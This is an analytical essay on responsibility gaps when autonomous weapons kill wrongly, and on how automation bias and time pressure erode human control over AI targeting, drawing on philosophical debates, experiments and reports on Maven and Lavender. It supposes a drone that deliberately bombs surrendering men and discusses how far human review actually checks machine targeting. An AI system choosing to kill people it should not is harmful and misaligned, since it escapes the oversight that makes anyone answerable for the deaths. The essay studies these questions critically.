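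Sparrow gives two reasons for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case responsibility passes to whoever uses it anyway. A weapon that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

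An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible if a shell lands in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk. Sparrow thinks officers are responsible in the same way for existing autonomous weapons, and for future ones if they are merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more the weapon decides for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its decisions.

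The drone can't be held responsible because nobody can punish it. An army could lock it up or give it electric shocks, but in Sparrow's view this would be punishment only if the drone suffered. Its suffering would also have to make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, which would defeat the purpose of building it.

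Sparrow therefore places these weapons between tools and persons, next to child soldiers. Children who fight make choices that their commanders don't control, but they don't understand what they are doing well enough to deserve punishment. In his dilemma, Robillard denies that a weapon could occupy this middle position.

Even if one could, the third step looks doubtful. Sparrow says that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does, but this isn't how we think about people. A colonel who puts a known sadist in charge of prisoners shares responsibility for what the sadist does to them, even though the sadist chose to do it. Sparrow could reply that the first colonel had been warned about the sadist, while the colonel in the valley had no such warning about the drone. But then her excuse is that she didn't know, which has little to do with the drone's autonomy.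 She would have the same excuse if a pilot with a spotless record had murdered the men, although the army could then put the pilot on trial.

### Blame, guilt, compensation and explanation

Responsibility for the thirty deaths can mean any of four things. *Moral blame* requires that somebody acted badly, for instance out of malice or carelessness. *Criminal guilt* requires proof that a particular person committed a defined crime, usually with a certain state of mind. *State liability* means that a country has to make amends, normally with money, for what its armed forces did, even if no individual was at fault. The *duty to explain* is an obligation, which innocent people can also have, to tell the victims' families what happened and to give reasons for one's actions.

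If nobody was careless, there is no obvious person to blame or convict for the bombing in the valley. It is easier to hold the state liable. The 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions makes a country responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and its forces sent the drone. The country could still argue that an honest mistake breaks no rule, or refuse to pay, and the families may have no court that can force it to pay.

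Sparrow shifts between these meanings of responsibility. He says that relatives are entitled to an answer, which concerns the duty to explain, but he denies that the machine can be responsible because nobody can punish it. A reply to him may therefore succeed for one kind of responsibility but not another.

### What the commander controls

Johannes Himmelreich denies that the colonel lacked the control that responsibility requires. He says that a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

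- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

By this test, the colonel did not control whether these thirty men died. If they had been standing a little further from the road, the same order might have killed nobody. But she did control the broader outcome that a drone patrolled the valley and might bomb someone, because no drone would have been there without her order. Himmelreich holds her responsible for imposing that risk, but not for these particular deaths.

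Himmelreich compares her with a killer who has two people at his mercy and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him. Because the killer wanted somebody dead, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky rescue in which the climber and a ranger both die. She wanted nobody to die and may have done nothing wrong, but she still has to explain why she took the risk.

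Himmelreich mostly discusses a drone that mistakes surrendering soldiers for legitimate targets. He thinks the same reasoning applies if the drone intends to kill people it shouldn't, because the commander takes that risk too. She also can't easily say that she couldn't have foreseen a mistake, since everyone knows that no soldier or weapon can perfectly tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

This reply establishes less than it first appears to. "The drone patrols the valley and either bombs someone or doesn't" is true whenever the drone patrols the valley, so the colonel's control over this outcome is just her control over whether to launch, which Sparrow never denied. Himmelreich's useful point is that launching is enough to make her answerable, meaning that others may demand her reasons. He doesn't claim that it makes her blameworthy, which would depend on what she knew and whether she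 was reckless. She also can't fully answer the families, because she can explain why she sent the drone but not why it bombed men under a white sheet.

One could also hold the colonel responsible for the deaths themselves. Himmelreich points out that three claims can't all be true: that she didn't control the deaths, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for the deaths. He rejects the third. Someone who believes in moral luck would reject the second. On this view, a man who speeds past a school is responsible for hitting a child, even though the child stepped into the road by chance. But he was already doing something wrong by speeding, and as far as anyone can tell, the colonel had done nothing wrong before the deaths.

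### A signature before the launch

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument. They agree that neither the programmers nor the machine is responsible, and that it would be unfair to blame an officer afterwards for a robot's crimes. But they argue that a general or a president could agree in advance, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. They think punishing this person would be fair because she consented, even if nothing else connected her to the killing.

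A defence minister who signed such an agreement might lose her office or go to prison for what the drone later did. Champagne and Tonkens don't endorse these weapons, but they expect that someone with so much at stake would work hard to make sure the weapons operated properly. In their view, the army shouldn't use the weapons if nobody is willing to sign. They add that the person who signs should also get credit for anything admirable a weapon does.

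Consent can make it fair for someone to bear a burden, but it can't make her guilty. If a murderer's mother sincerely offers to serve his sentence, no court will accept, because she didn't kill anyone. Champagne and Tonkens, like Filler, use the example of a ship's captain, but a captain is in charge of her crew, while the person who signs an agreement to take responsibility for a weapon may have no other connection with it. Such an agreement therefore works badly for prison and best for things that one person can owe on another's behalf, such as compensation, an explanation or a resignation.

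The incentive also depends on whether the person who signs expects anyone to enforce the agreement. A president who appoints the investigators might sign readily because he doesn't expect them to hold him responsible.

### Failures within an agreed limit

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller say that its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that it is negligent to give weapons to people who aren't competent to use them, even if they are nearly competent, and that the same is true of giving weapons to a nearly autonomous robot.

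The colonel would reply that the tests had shown the drone was competent. Simpson and Müller deal with such cases by comparing weapons to bridges. An official decides how strong a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If the bridge collapses under an ordinary car, somebody has failed at one of these tasks. If a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it stronger would have done more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system must be.

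Governments would similarly decide how often an autonomous weapon may attack people it shouldn't. Engineers would have to meet that limit, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions the limit covers. A single attack usually can't show whether the weapon met the limit, just as one patient's hallucinations don't show that a malaria drug is too dangerous, so investigators would need the record of every attack by weapons of the same type.

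For example, the limit might be one wrongful attack in a thousand. If the drones make far more than that, somebody built, tested or used them badly and is to blame. If they don't, nobody is to blame for the thirty deaths. The record may also be too short to tell. A type of drone that exactly meets this limit has about an 18% chance of making at least one wrongful attack in its first 200, so one bombing early in the war would be very weak evidence that the drones exceed it.

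Simpson and Müller admit that their scheme leaves a "blameworthiness" gap, though somebody may still owe compensation. They think the gap is acceptable if the weapon distributes risk fairly. A critic might object that the weapon can't do this, because an army that sends robots protects its own soldiers but creates a new danger for the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with imaginary policies for a population of 20 million.

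| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Some people worse off | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Simpson and Müller reject the third policy because, although it saves more lives than the second, it multiplies a million people's risk by five to benefit everyone else. They accept the fourth, provided that no equal policy would do as well, because it makes everyone safer, even though some people gain more than others. An autonomous weapon is like the fourth policy if it spares the army's own soldiers and also leaves enemy civilians safer than human troops would. Simpson and Müller require this, and also that the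 risk be as low as technology allows.

Their condition concerns a civilian's total risk of wrongful death, so it also rules out a more accurate machine that kills more civilians because it carries out many more strikes.

But Simpson and Müller apply the condition to noncombatants as a group, and the case of the men in the valley shows why this isn't enough. A drone might be good at recognising children but bad at recognising white sheets. Civilians would then be safer than if human troops attacked, but enemies who tried to surrender would be in more danger, and for them the drone would be like the third policy. Governments would therefore have to set a separate limit for each kind of person the law protects.

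### Too many people to ask

Maximilian Kiener believes that when AI does harm, there are usually too many responsible people, not too few. His *AI and Responsibility* starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would be callous to tell the parents that this was bad luck and nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation even though he isn't to blame.

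Kiener thinks anyone owes such an explanation if they helped cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He calls this "strict moral answerability", where "strict" means it doesn't require fault. Unlike someone under strict liability, the driver can avoid blame by showing he took care, but he still owes an explanation.

Kiener's AI examples are mostly self-driving vehicles, which involve engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users. A similar list for the drone would include the people who chose its training images, those who tested and certified it, and the colonel. Adding names to the list doesn't by itself reduce anyone's responsibility. If two assassins each fire a fatal bullet at the same moment, each is fully responsible for the death. When several people each contribute something that wouldn't have been enough alone, all of them have an obligation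 to answer for the result, though some may have a stronger one. An engineer whose backup system never came into operation didn't contribute to the bombing, so they don't have to answer for it.

Kiener acknowledges that nobody can hold hundreds of people to account in practice, and that singling out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust.

The agreement in advance could help here. In earlier work, Kiener argued that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for what autonomous weapons do just by declaring that they are. The strongest objection was that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. He now replies that some responsibility already existed, and that the declaration lets others hold one person to it without treating her unjustly. This is a better defence of the minister's signature than consent alone, provided she had some part in sending the drone and a duty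 to guard against this kind of harm.

An explanation may not be enough. The lorry driver can answer simply by saying that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Thirty families might find little comfort in hearing this from forty engineers. Kiener allows for blame if the answers reveal a fault, but he doubts that people would need it otherwise, once they had a fair system for making each other answer. His doubt is plausible if the drone mistook the sheet for something else, but less so if it recognised the surrender and bombed the men anyway, because we would certainly want to blame a person who did that.

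### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these have to be a problem. Huzeyfe Demirtas takes a similar view in a 2025 article whose title calls the AI responsibility gap "not new, inevitable, unproblematic". Someone with this view could say that nobody is responsible for the deaths in the valley, and that the army should focus on preventing the next bombing.

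Such gaps are probably not new. Simpson and Müller mention deaths from lightning and crocodiles, for which there is normally nobody to blame. But a country launched the drone, so the families of the men in the valley can at least complain to that country, unlike a family that loses someone to lightning.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that accepting that there is a responsibility gap while remaining unmoved by it makes no sense once we understand the words. He compares it to talking about calamities that don't bother anyone. Kiener similarly points out that nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but we don't call this a gap because we never expected anyone to be.

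Champagne seems right about the word "gap", which suggests that something is missing. But Königs could give up the word and say only that nobody is responsible and nobody needs to be. Champagne would then have to explain why somebody needs to be, and the answer depends on what responsibility is for. A consequentialist who values responsibility mainly as a deterrent may be satisfied if the state pays heavily and the manufacturer loses its contracts. But if, as Sparrow thinks, respect for the dead requires us to hold someone responsible, preventing future deaths does not meet that obligation.

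### Criminal guilt

Heller claims that criminal law has similar gaps when human soldiers kill wrongly. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter has usually committed no war crime, so the civilian's family sees nobody convicted either. If the drone misread the white sheet, the thirty families are in much the same position as if a pilot had misread it.

Bo concentrates on the mental element of war crimes, the state of mind a prosecutor has to prove. Under the Statute of the International Criminal Court, this normally means intent and knowledge. Killing someone who has surrendered is a crime under the Statute only if the accused knew the facts that protected the victim. The colonel was miles away and knew nothing about the sheet. At most, she knew that the drone might bomb people like these and took the chance. Lawyers call this recklessness, and they disagree about whether it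 is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for some attacks on civilians, but the Statute seems to require more. Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon in good faith will usually be taking this kind of risk, so they may be very hard to convict.

A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish her subordinates' crimes. This rule doesn't help much in the valley case, because it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one.

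Heller and Bo could both be right, because the size of the responsibility gap depends on why people die. The gap is similar for soldiers and machines when they kill by honest mistake. But a court can convict a pilot who bombs men she knows have surrendered, and it can't convict a drone that does the same. If machines never murder anyone, though, there are no murders to punish. Suppose that in one campaign soldiers would wrongly kill 100 people, 90 by honest mistake and ten deliberately, and courts would convict the murderers of all ten. Machines would wrongly kill 60, all by mistake. With machines, the share of wrongful deaths for which nobody is guilty rises from 90% to 100%, but the number of those deaths falls from 90 to 60. Someone who cares about results will prefer the machines. Sparrow's objection concerns what is typical of a weapon, so he would look at the share.

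These figures leave out carelessness. An army can discipline a soldier who fires without looking properly, even if he isn't a war criminal. With the drone, the careless act may be a decision about training images that an engineer made several years earlier, at a company that no longer exists. That decision could be as blameworthy as the soldier's carelessness, but investigators are much less likely to find it.

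The colonel's legal position would also change if she launched the same drone again the next day, because she would now know what it does to people who surrender. If the drone kept doing this and she kept launching it, a prosecutor could argue that she knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events, which can count as intent under the Statute. So the gap in criminal law is widest for a weapon's first failure and narrows with each failure the commander learns about.

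### The comparison with landmines

A landmine also kills people whom nobody chose. Sparrow says anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies. Most states have banned them under a 1997 treaty. By contrast, the ethicist Wood (2026) uses anti-tank mines to argue that people can control a weapon through the decisions they make before they use it. Soldiers who plant anti-tank mines have no control over them when they explode, yet planting them isn't inherently wrong.

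The comparison doesn't support Sparrow's argument as well as it seems to. On his own account, a thing with no autonomy can't relieve anyone of responsibility, so if a mine kills a farmer, the person who laid it is responsible. The wrong is that she ignores this responsibility. A mine therefore can't illustrate Sparrow's complaint about a truly autonomous weapon, which is that there is no responsibility for anyone to take.

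Mines and drones also differ in practical ways, some of which make it harder to blame a drone's users and some easier. A mine explodes under anything heavy enough, so whoever lays it knows exactly what will set it off, even if she can't tell who will step on it. The people who launch a drone may not know what rule it has learned, which gives them a better excuse. But a mine can stay dangerous for decades, and by then the people who laid it may be dead and their maps lost. A drone has to land within hours, and the army should have a record of who launched it. A drone can also be much better than a mine at telling people apart. If it isn't, and its user knows this, she has no better excuse than someone who mines a path to a school.

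### When nobody has settled what was right

Everyone agrees that a drone should not bomb men who are surrendering, so investigators of such a strike at least know that something went wrong. When people disagree about what a weapon should have done, investigators may not even know whether anything went wrong.

In another hypothetical case, the drone bombs an enemy headquarters and kills 80 civilians, exactly as it predicted. The army never set a limit on civilian deaths, and the engineers let the software calculate one from past strikes. The experts in the experiment by Statman and colleagues disagreed so widely that investigators could find some who would call the strike excessive and others who would call it reasonable. Without knowing whether anyone did wrong, the investigators would struggle to say who was responsible.

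Strictly speaking, this isn't a responsibility gap, because a gap requires a wrongful harm. But it would look the same to the families of those killed, and it could hide real faults. An engineer who gave the limit no thought can defend it by citing a professor who would have set it higher. Simpson and Müller's scheme has a similar weakness, because investigators can't blame anyone for exceeding an error rate that nobody has set.

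Disagreement about how many deaths to accept does less damage if someone still sets a limit. If a minister sets it at 50 and the drone carries out a strike that its software estimates will kill 80, something has clearly failed. If she sets it at 100, many people will think she chose badly, but they will know whom to argue with. The gap in responsibility widens when people launch the weapon without settling the limit, because the machine then acts on one that no one has defended and that everyone involved can later disown.

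### What would close the gap

Wood proposes restricting the weapon before launch. He argues that an unsupervised weapon can still carry out its user's will if she limits where, when and what it may attack. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. An army could keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when the farmers are at home. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks people need to be in the first but not always in the second.

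If the colonel had restricted her drone to armoured vehicles, thirty men on foot would not have matched its target profile. The drone might still have bombed a tank crew waving a sheet from the turret, so the restriction only narrows the gap. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith. He rules out weapons that go on learning after launch, which matters a great deal for responsibility because the colonel can't rely on test results for a weapon that has changed since the tests.

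States discussing these weapons at the United Nations have moved in a similar direction. Wood quotes a 2025 draft in which their group of experts calls for effects that are "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" and for a "responsible chain of command". Traceable effects would help investigators find the engineer who chose the training images, but someone would still have to decide what to do if she turned out to have been careful.

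The replies to Sparrow suggest different remedies for different kinds of responsibility. To meet the duty to explain, the army could name an officer before each mission who sets the limits, has the power to refuse, and must answer to the families if something goes wrong. The state could promise to pay compensation without waiting for proof of fault. To make it possible to assign blame, governments could publish the error rates they accept for civilians, the wounded and people who surrender, so that investigators could compare the record with them. Countries could also make it a crime to launch an autonomous weapon recklessly, for instance in conditions it had not been tested in, so that a prosecutor would not have to show that the officer intended anyone's death.

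With these measures in place, the families of the thirty men would receive money, an account of what happened and the name of someone who has to face them. If nobody was careless, nobody would be convicted, just as nobody is after a pilot's honest mistake. If the drone killed the men deliberately, none of these measures would identify a person guilty of murder, and Sparrow's objection would still stand. The best response to that possibility is to avoid launching any weapon that could intend such a killing.

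The measures also depend on the named officer having enough time and knowledge to refuse a launch. If she approves forty launches in an hour based on a computer's output, the victims' families will learn her name, but she may not be able to tell them much about why the drone was there.

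## What happens to human judgement when machines select targets

An officer who approves forty launches in an hour has ninety seconds for each. That is long enough to read a summary, look at a picture and press a button, and the army will correctly record that a person made the decision. But if she would also have approved a school bus that the computer had proposed by mistake, her judgement made no difference, and the computer in effect chose the target.

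To catch such a mistake she needs three things, which *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* treats as the parts of meaningful human control. Definitions of that term vary, but it requires people to keep enough understanding of and influence over each use of force. First, she has to understand what the system concluded, on what basis, and how it tends to go wrong, which is harder if nobody can interpret the program. Second, she needs time to use that understanding, and a long queue of targets leaves her less of it. Third, she must be able, in practice, to withhold, change or abort the attack, and she can't abort it after launching a missile that can't be recalled.

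An officer who has all of this may still defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Both can be deadly. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence system killed three people. Failures in the system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, and the established practice of relying on the automatic settings made them more likely. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the combat system on the *Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output.

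### Taking a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures, in which part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep their own or switch. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, whether it had gone through extensive testing, and whether its advice was right.

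Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, people with the least background in AI switched an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting with a little knowledge of AI and more careful with a lot. But these rates count every change of answer, including switches to a correct answer, which don't show bias.

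Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the original survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university. On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, 8% of the cadets' answers and 18% of the public's followed it, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

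The cadets had scored 77% in practice and the public 52%. With two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their answers. Since the gap remained after the adjustment for practice scores, skill probably doesn't explain all of it. Kahn and colleagues suspect military training helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and the cadets were not yet officers.

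The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, about as often as the public. This probably overstates their aversion to algorithms. It counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it, and the percentage is based on 516 trials, about the total number of easy trials in which cadets received AI advice. The figure therefore seems to include cadets who were right from the start and didn't switch because the AI agreed with them.

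*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants flew a simulated drone mission after being reminded that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, they saw eight pictures for about two thirds of a second each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that its opinions were random.

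| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions about killing that participants reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct identifications at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct identifications after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most first answers were right, so giving way to random disagreement spoiled more answers than it corrected. In the second experiment, participants ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. Even when a plain machine displayed its answers in a text box, people changed about 65% of the identifications it disputed.

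Someone who is right 70% of the time should usually change their mind when an adviser who is right 90% of the time disagrees. The participants' mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was the better judge. In the second experiment, they rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

Holbrook and colleagues did not test soldiers, and they say their task bears no resemblance to how armies identify targets. But the choice of participants may not be the only reason their results differ from those at West Point. Cadets who doubted the AI on the easier aircraft pictures could look at the wings again. In the drone task, the symbol had disappeared, so participants had only an uncertain memory to check the robot's answer against. An officer who can call up a live picture of the target is more like the cadets, while one who has only the software's own summary is closer to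 the participants who followed a robot's random advice.

Holbrook and his co-authors suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's recommendation. That might help, but their participants had already given an answer before hearing the robot's, and they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with. Access to separate evidence would probably help more.

### Feeling responsible

Officers who merely confirm a machine's choice may also feel less responsible for the result. Adriana Salatino and her colleagues at Belgium's Royal Military Academy have studied this with officer cadets. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets played drone operators. Their screen showed a thousand allied soldiers in groups of ten and, in two thirds of rounds, one enemy. If they left the enemy alone, five allies would die, but attacking might kill allies who were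 too close. The cadets decided without help, with information about the risk, or with a recommendation on whether to attack.

People may exaggerate how responsible they feel because it sounds good, so the researchers also used intentional binding, the tendency to perceive less time between an action and its result when the action is deliberate. The cadets estimated this interval, and a longer estimate suggested a weaker sense of having caused the outcome. The experiment was mainly a trial of the method. But in an earlier flight simulation by Berberian and colleagues, which used the same measure, participants' sense of control weakened as automation increased.

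In a later drone experiment, reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers to rate their responsibility on a scale from −100 ("not at all") to 100 ("fully responsible"). The participants had either fifteen or four seconds to decide on each attack. Their average rating was 75.2 when they decided alone and 69.1 when an AI advised them. It was also slightly lower with four seconds than with fifteen (70.8 against 73.3), and the researchers found that the time limit had a particularly strong effect in morally difficult scenarios.

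A drop of six points on a 200-point scale is small. The researchers report differences in behaviour only between kinds of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the morally difficult ones and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong. So participants felt a little less responsible, but the experiment doesn't show that they decided any differently. They may also have been right to feel less responsible, if someone else had designed the advice they were using.

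*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint about another experiment with cadets and officers, examines behaviour more directly. The researchers chose morally difficult situations from 128 that five officers had rated. The AI sometimes gave obviously wrong advice. Participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations when they had the AI's help, but time pressure didn't increase the effect. They again felt less responsible with the AI, especially when rushed. When its advice was wrong, though, they seemed to reassess their own responsibility, which suggests that an obvious mistake can make people pay attention again.

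People don't necessarily trust a machine's ethics. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of military decision-making, participants received advice on a moral question from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot questioned its authority, and one wrote that "he is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. A machine might still influence a moral decision even if nobody regards it as a moral authority, and people may not notice the influence if they can find a good reason for the decision afterwards.

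### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

Reports about real wars contain more evidence about speed than about judgement. The American Maven Smart System is decision-support software that combines data from many sources and uses machine vision to help identify targets. Kahn and her co-authors cite research by Emelia Probasco, who found that twenty people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff. In the American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026, U.S. Central Command reportedly used Maven to give senior commanders, within minutes, information that used to take hours or days. American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

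None of this shows how long anyone looked at a particular target, or how many proposals commanders refused. A faster search could leave more time for each decision, depending on how many targets the army wants. Suppose twenty people each work twelve hours a day and the software proposes a thousand targets a day. They have just over fourteen minutes for each target, or less than five minutes per person if three people have to check every one. If the software proposes five thousand a day and the army adds no staff, each of the three checkers has less than a minute per target.

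The Israeli systems are more controversial. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about twenty seconds on a name before authorising a strike. Another program, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

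It is well established that Israel used such software to help produce targets in Gaza. The claim that operators had only twenty seconds to review each target remains an allegation. Kahn and her colleagues think it is probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept, but they cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, and one newspaper's investigation can't settle the question either.

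If Kahn and her colleagues are right, the time analysts spend on each name matters less than it first appeared to, and the choice of confidence level matters more. Suppose a program accurately scores how likely each person is to be a fighter. If commanders require a score of 90%, at most one in ten of the people who only just qualify will be civilians. If they lower the requirement to 70%, that rises to three in ten. An analyst who then spends ten minutes on each name may still approve many civilians, because she is checking whether people meet the standard that commanders lowered.

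### Whether speed wears judgement down

Elke Schwarz argues that speed and the volume of data weaken moral judgement even when a person makes the final decision. Someone who has to keep pace with the software learns to ask questions that its output can settle, such as whether a score is high enough, and has fewer chances to ask whether the targeted person should die. On this view, putting a better officer in the same position doesn't help much.

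The claim about speed has some support. Salatino and her co-authors describe an experiment in which people with twelve seconds to accept or reject automated advice caught fewer of its errors than people with twenty-five. *Split-Second Decisions* found no such effect in moral choices. But these experiments last one session, and Schwarz is concerned with what happens to people who make such decisions every day. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre discusses a related fear, that soldiers who rely on software for ethical decisions will gradually lose the ability to make them unaided. The philosopher Shannon Vallor calls this moral deskilling. To test for it, researchers would have to follow the same officers for months and measure how well they judge without the software.

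Others argue that armies would be irresponsible to refuse AI's help. Meerveld and colleagues (2023) complain that the debate concentrates on weapons that fire by themselves and neglects what AI could do at every other stage of planning an operation, where human weaknesses also lead to deaths. Their argument is strong when software supplies something people would otherwise lack. The drone strike on the car in Kabul was arguably such a case, and the crew of the *Vincennes* would have spared the airliner if they had believed their computer.

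How often decision support helps in practice is much less certain. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, which describes Australian experiments with simulated battlefields, notes that there is little evidence for the assumption that labels from machine vision will reduce errors and improve ethical decisions.

Better software may also get less scrutiny. Reviewing earlier research, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose one program is wrong about 100 of a thousand targets, and its users catch half of the mistakes, so they attack 50 wrong targets. A better program is wrong about 20, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 2 of the mistakes, so they attack 18. Human judgement contributes much less with the better program, but 32 fewer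 attacks go wrong. Meerveld and his colleagues could reasonably call it irresponsible to give up that improvement. Schwarz could reply that the users have nearly stopped judging, and that nobody will be ready when the program meets a situation in which it's wrong half the time.

### One strike, judged two ways

There are two main proposals for keeping the decision human. Supporters of meaningful human control want people to understand and influence each use of force. Heller prefers to certify a weapon for a defined kind of situation and then let it work there without supervision.

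Software might report a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin next to some houses when the object is a mobile crane. If the army requires human control, the report goes to an officer, who decides whether to approve a strike. If she has ten minutes and a live picture from another drone, she may notice builders eating lunch beside the crane and refuse. She will probably approve the strike if she has only ninety seconds and the software's last hundred reports were correct.

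If the weapon had gone through certification, tests might have shown that it recognises launchers in open country as well as soldiers do, but does worse near buildings. People would then have certified it only for places at least a kilometre from any house. The weapon would have left the crane alone, and the builders' safety wouldn't have depended on how tired anyone was.

If the crane is in a remote quarry, though, the weapon is inside its certified area and attacks. An officer with ten minutes might have saved the quarry workers, but a hurried one would not have. Heller could add that an officer sometimes overrules a machine that is right, so involving her in the decision can also do harm. His approach deals well with problems that testers have thought of, but a person with enough time and some evidence of her own can deal with some that they haven't.

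The two proposals are compatible. An army could certify the officer and the software together, instead of assuming that her approval is a safeguard. It could mix proposals it knows to be wrong with the real ones, block any attack on them, and record how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of fake weapons to the scans. Suppose officers caught eight in ten of the planted mistakes with ten minutes for each proposal, but only one in ten with ninety seconds. The army would then know that their review gave very little protection at forty proposals an hour and a good deal at six. It would also need to count the correct proposals they refused.

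### What states and developers accept

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires testing and, for many autonomous weapons, review by senior officials. This is closer to Heller's certification than to approval of each attack, though the directive leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgement is "appropriate".

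Some AI developers have set limits on military use. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's most advanced AI systems weren't reliable enough for them. Better models could remove that objection. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons. The contract wording it published covers cases where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the promise depends on those rules. Neither company's limit stops a model from proposing targets to an officer who approves them too quickly.

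Governments are aware of automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration that calls for training to reduce it, and a draft from the United Nations talks in May 2025 directed states to "detect, correct or mitigate" it as far as possible. Neither document specifies how much checking is enough.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of possible rules for autonomous weapons, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according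 to Khaama Press. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a proposal.

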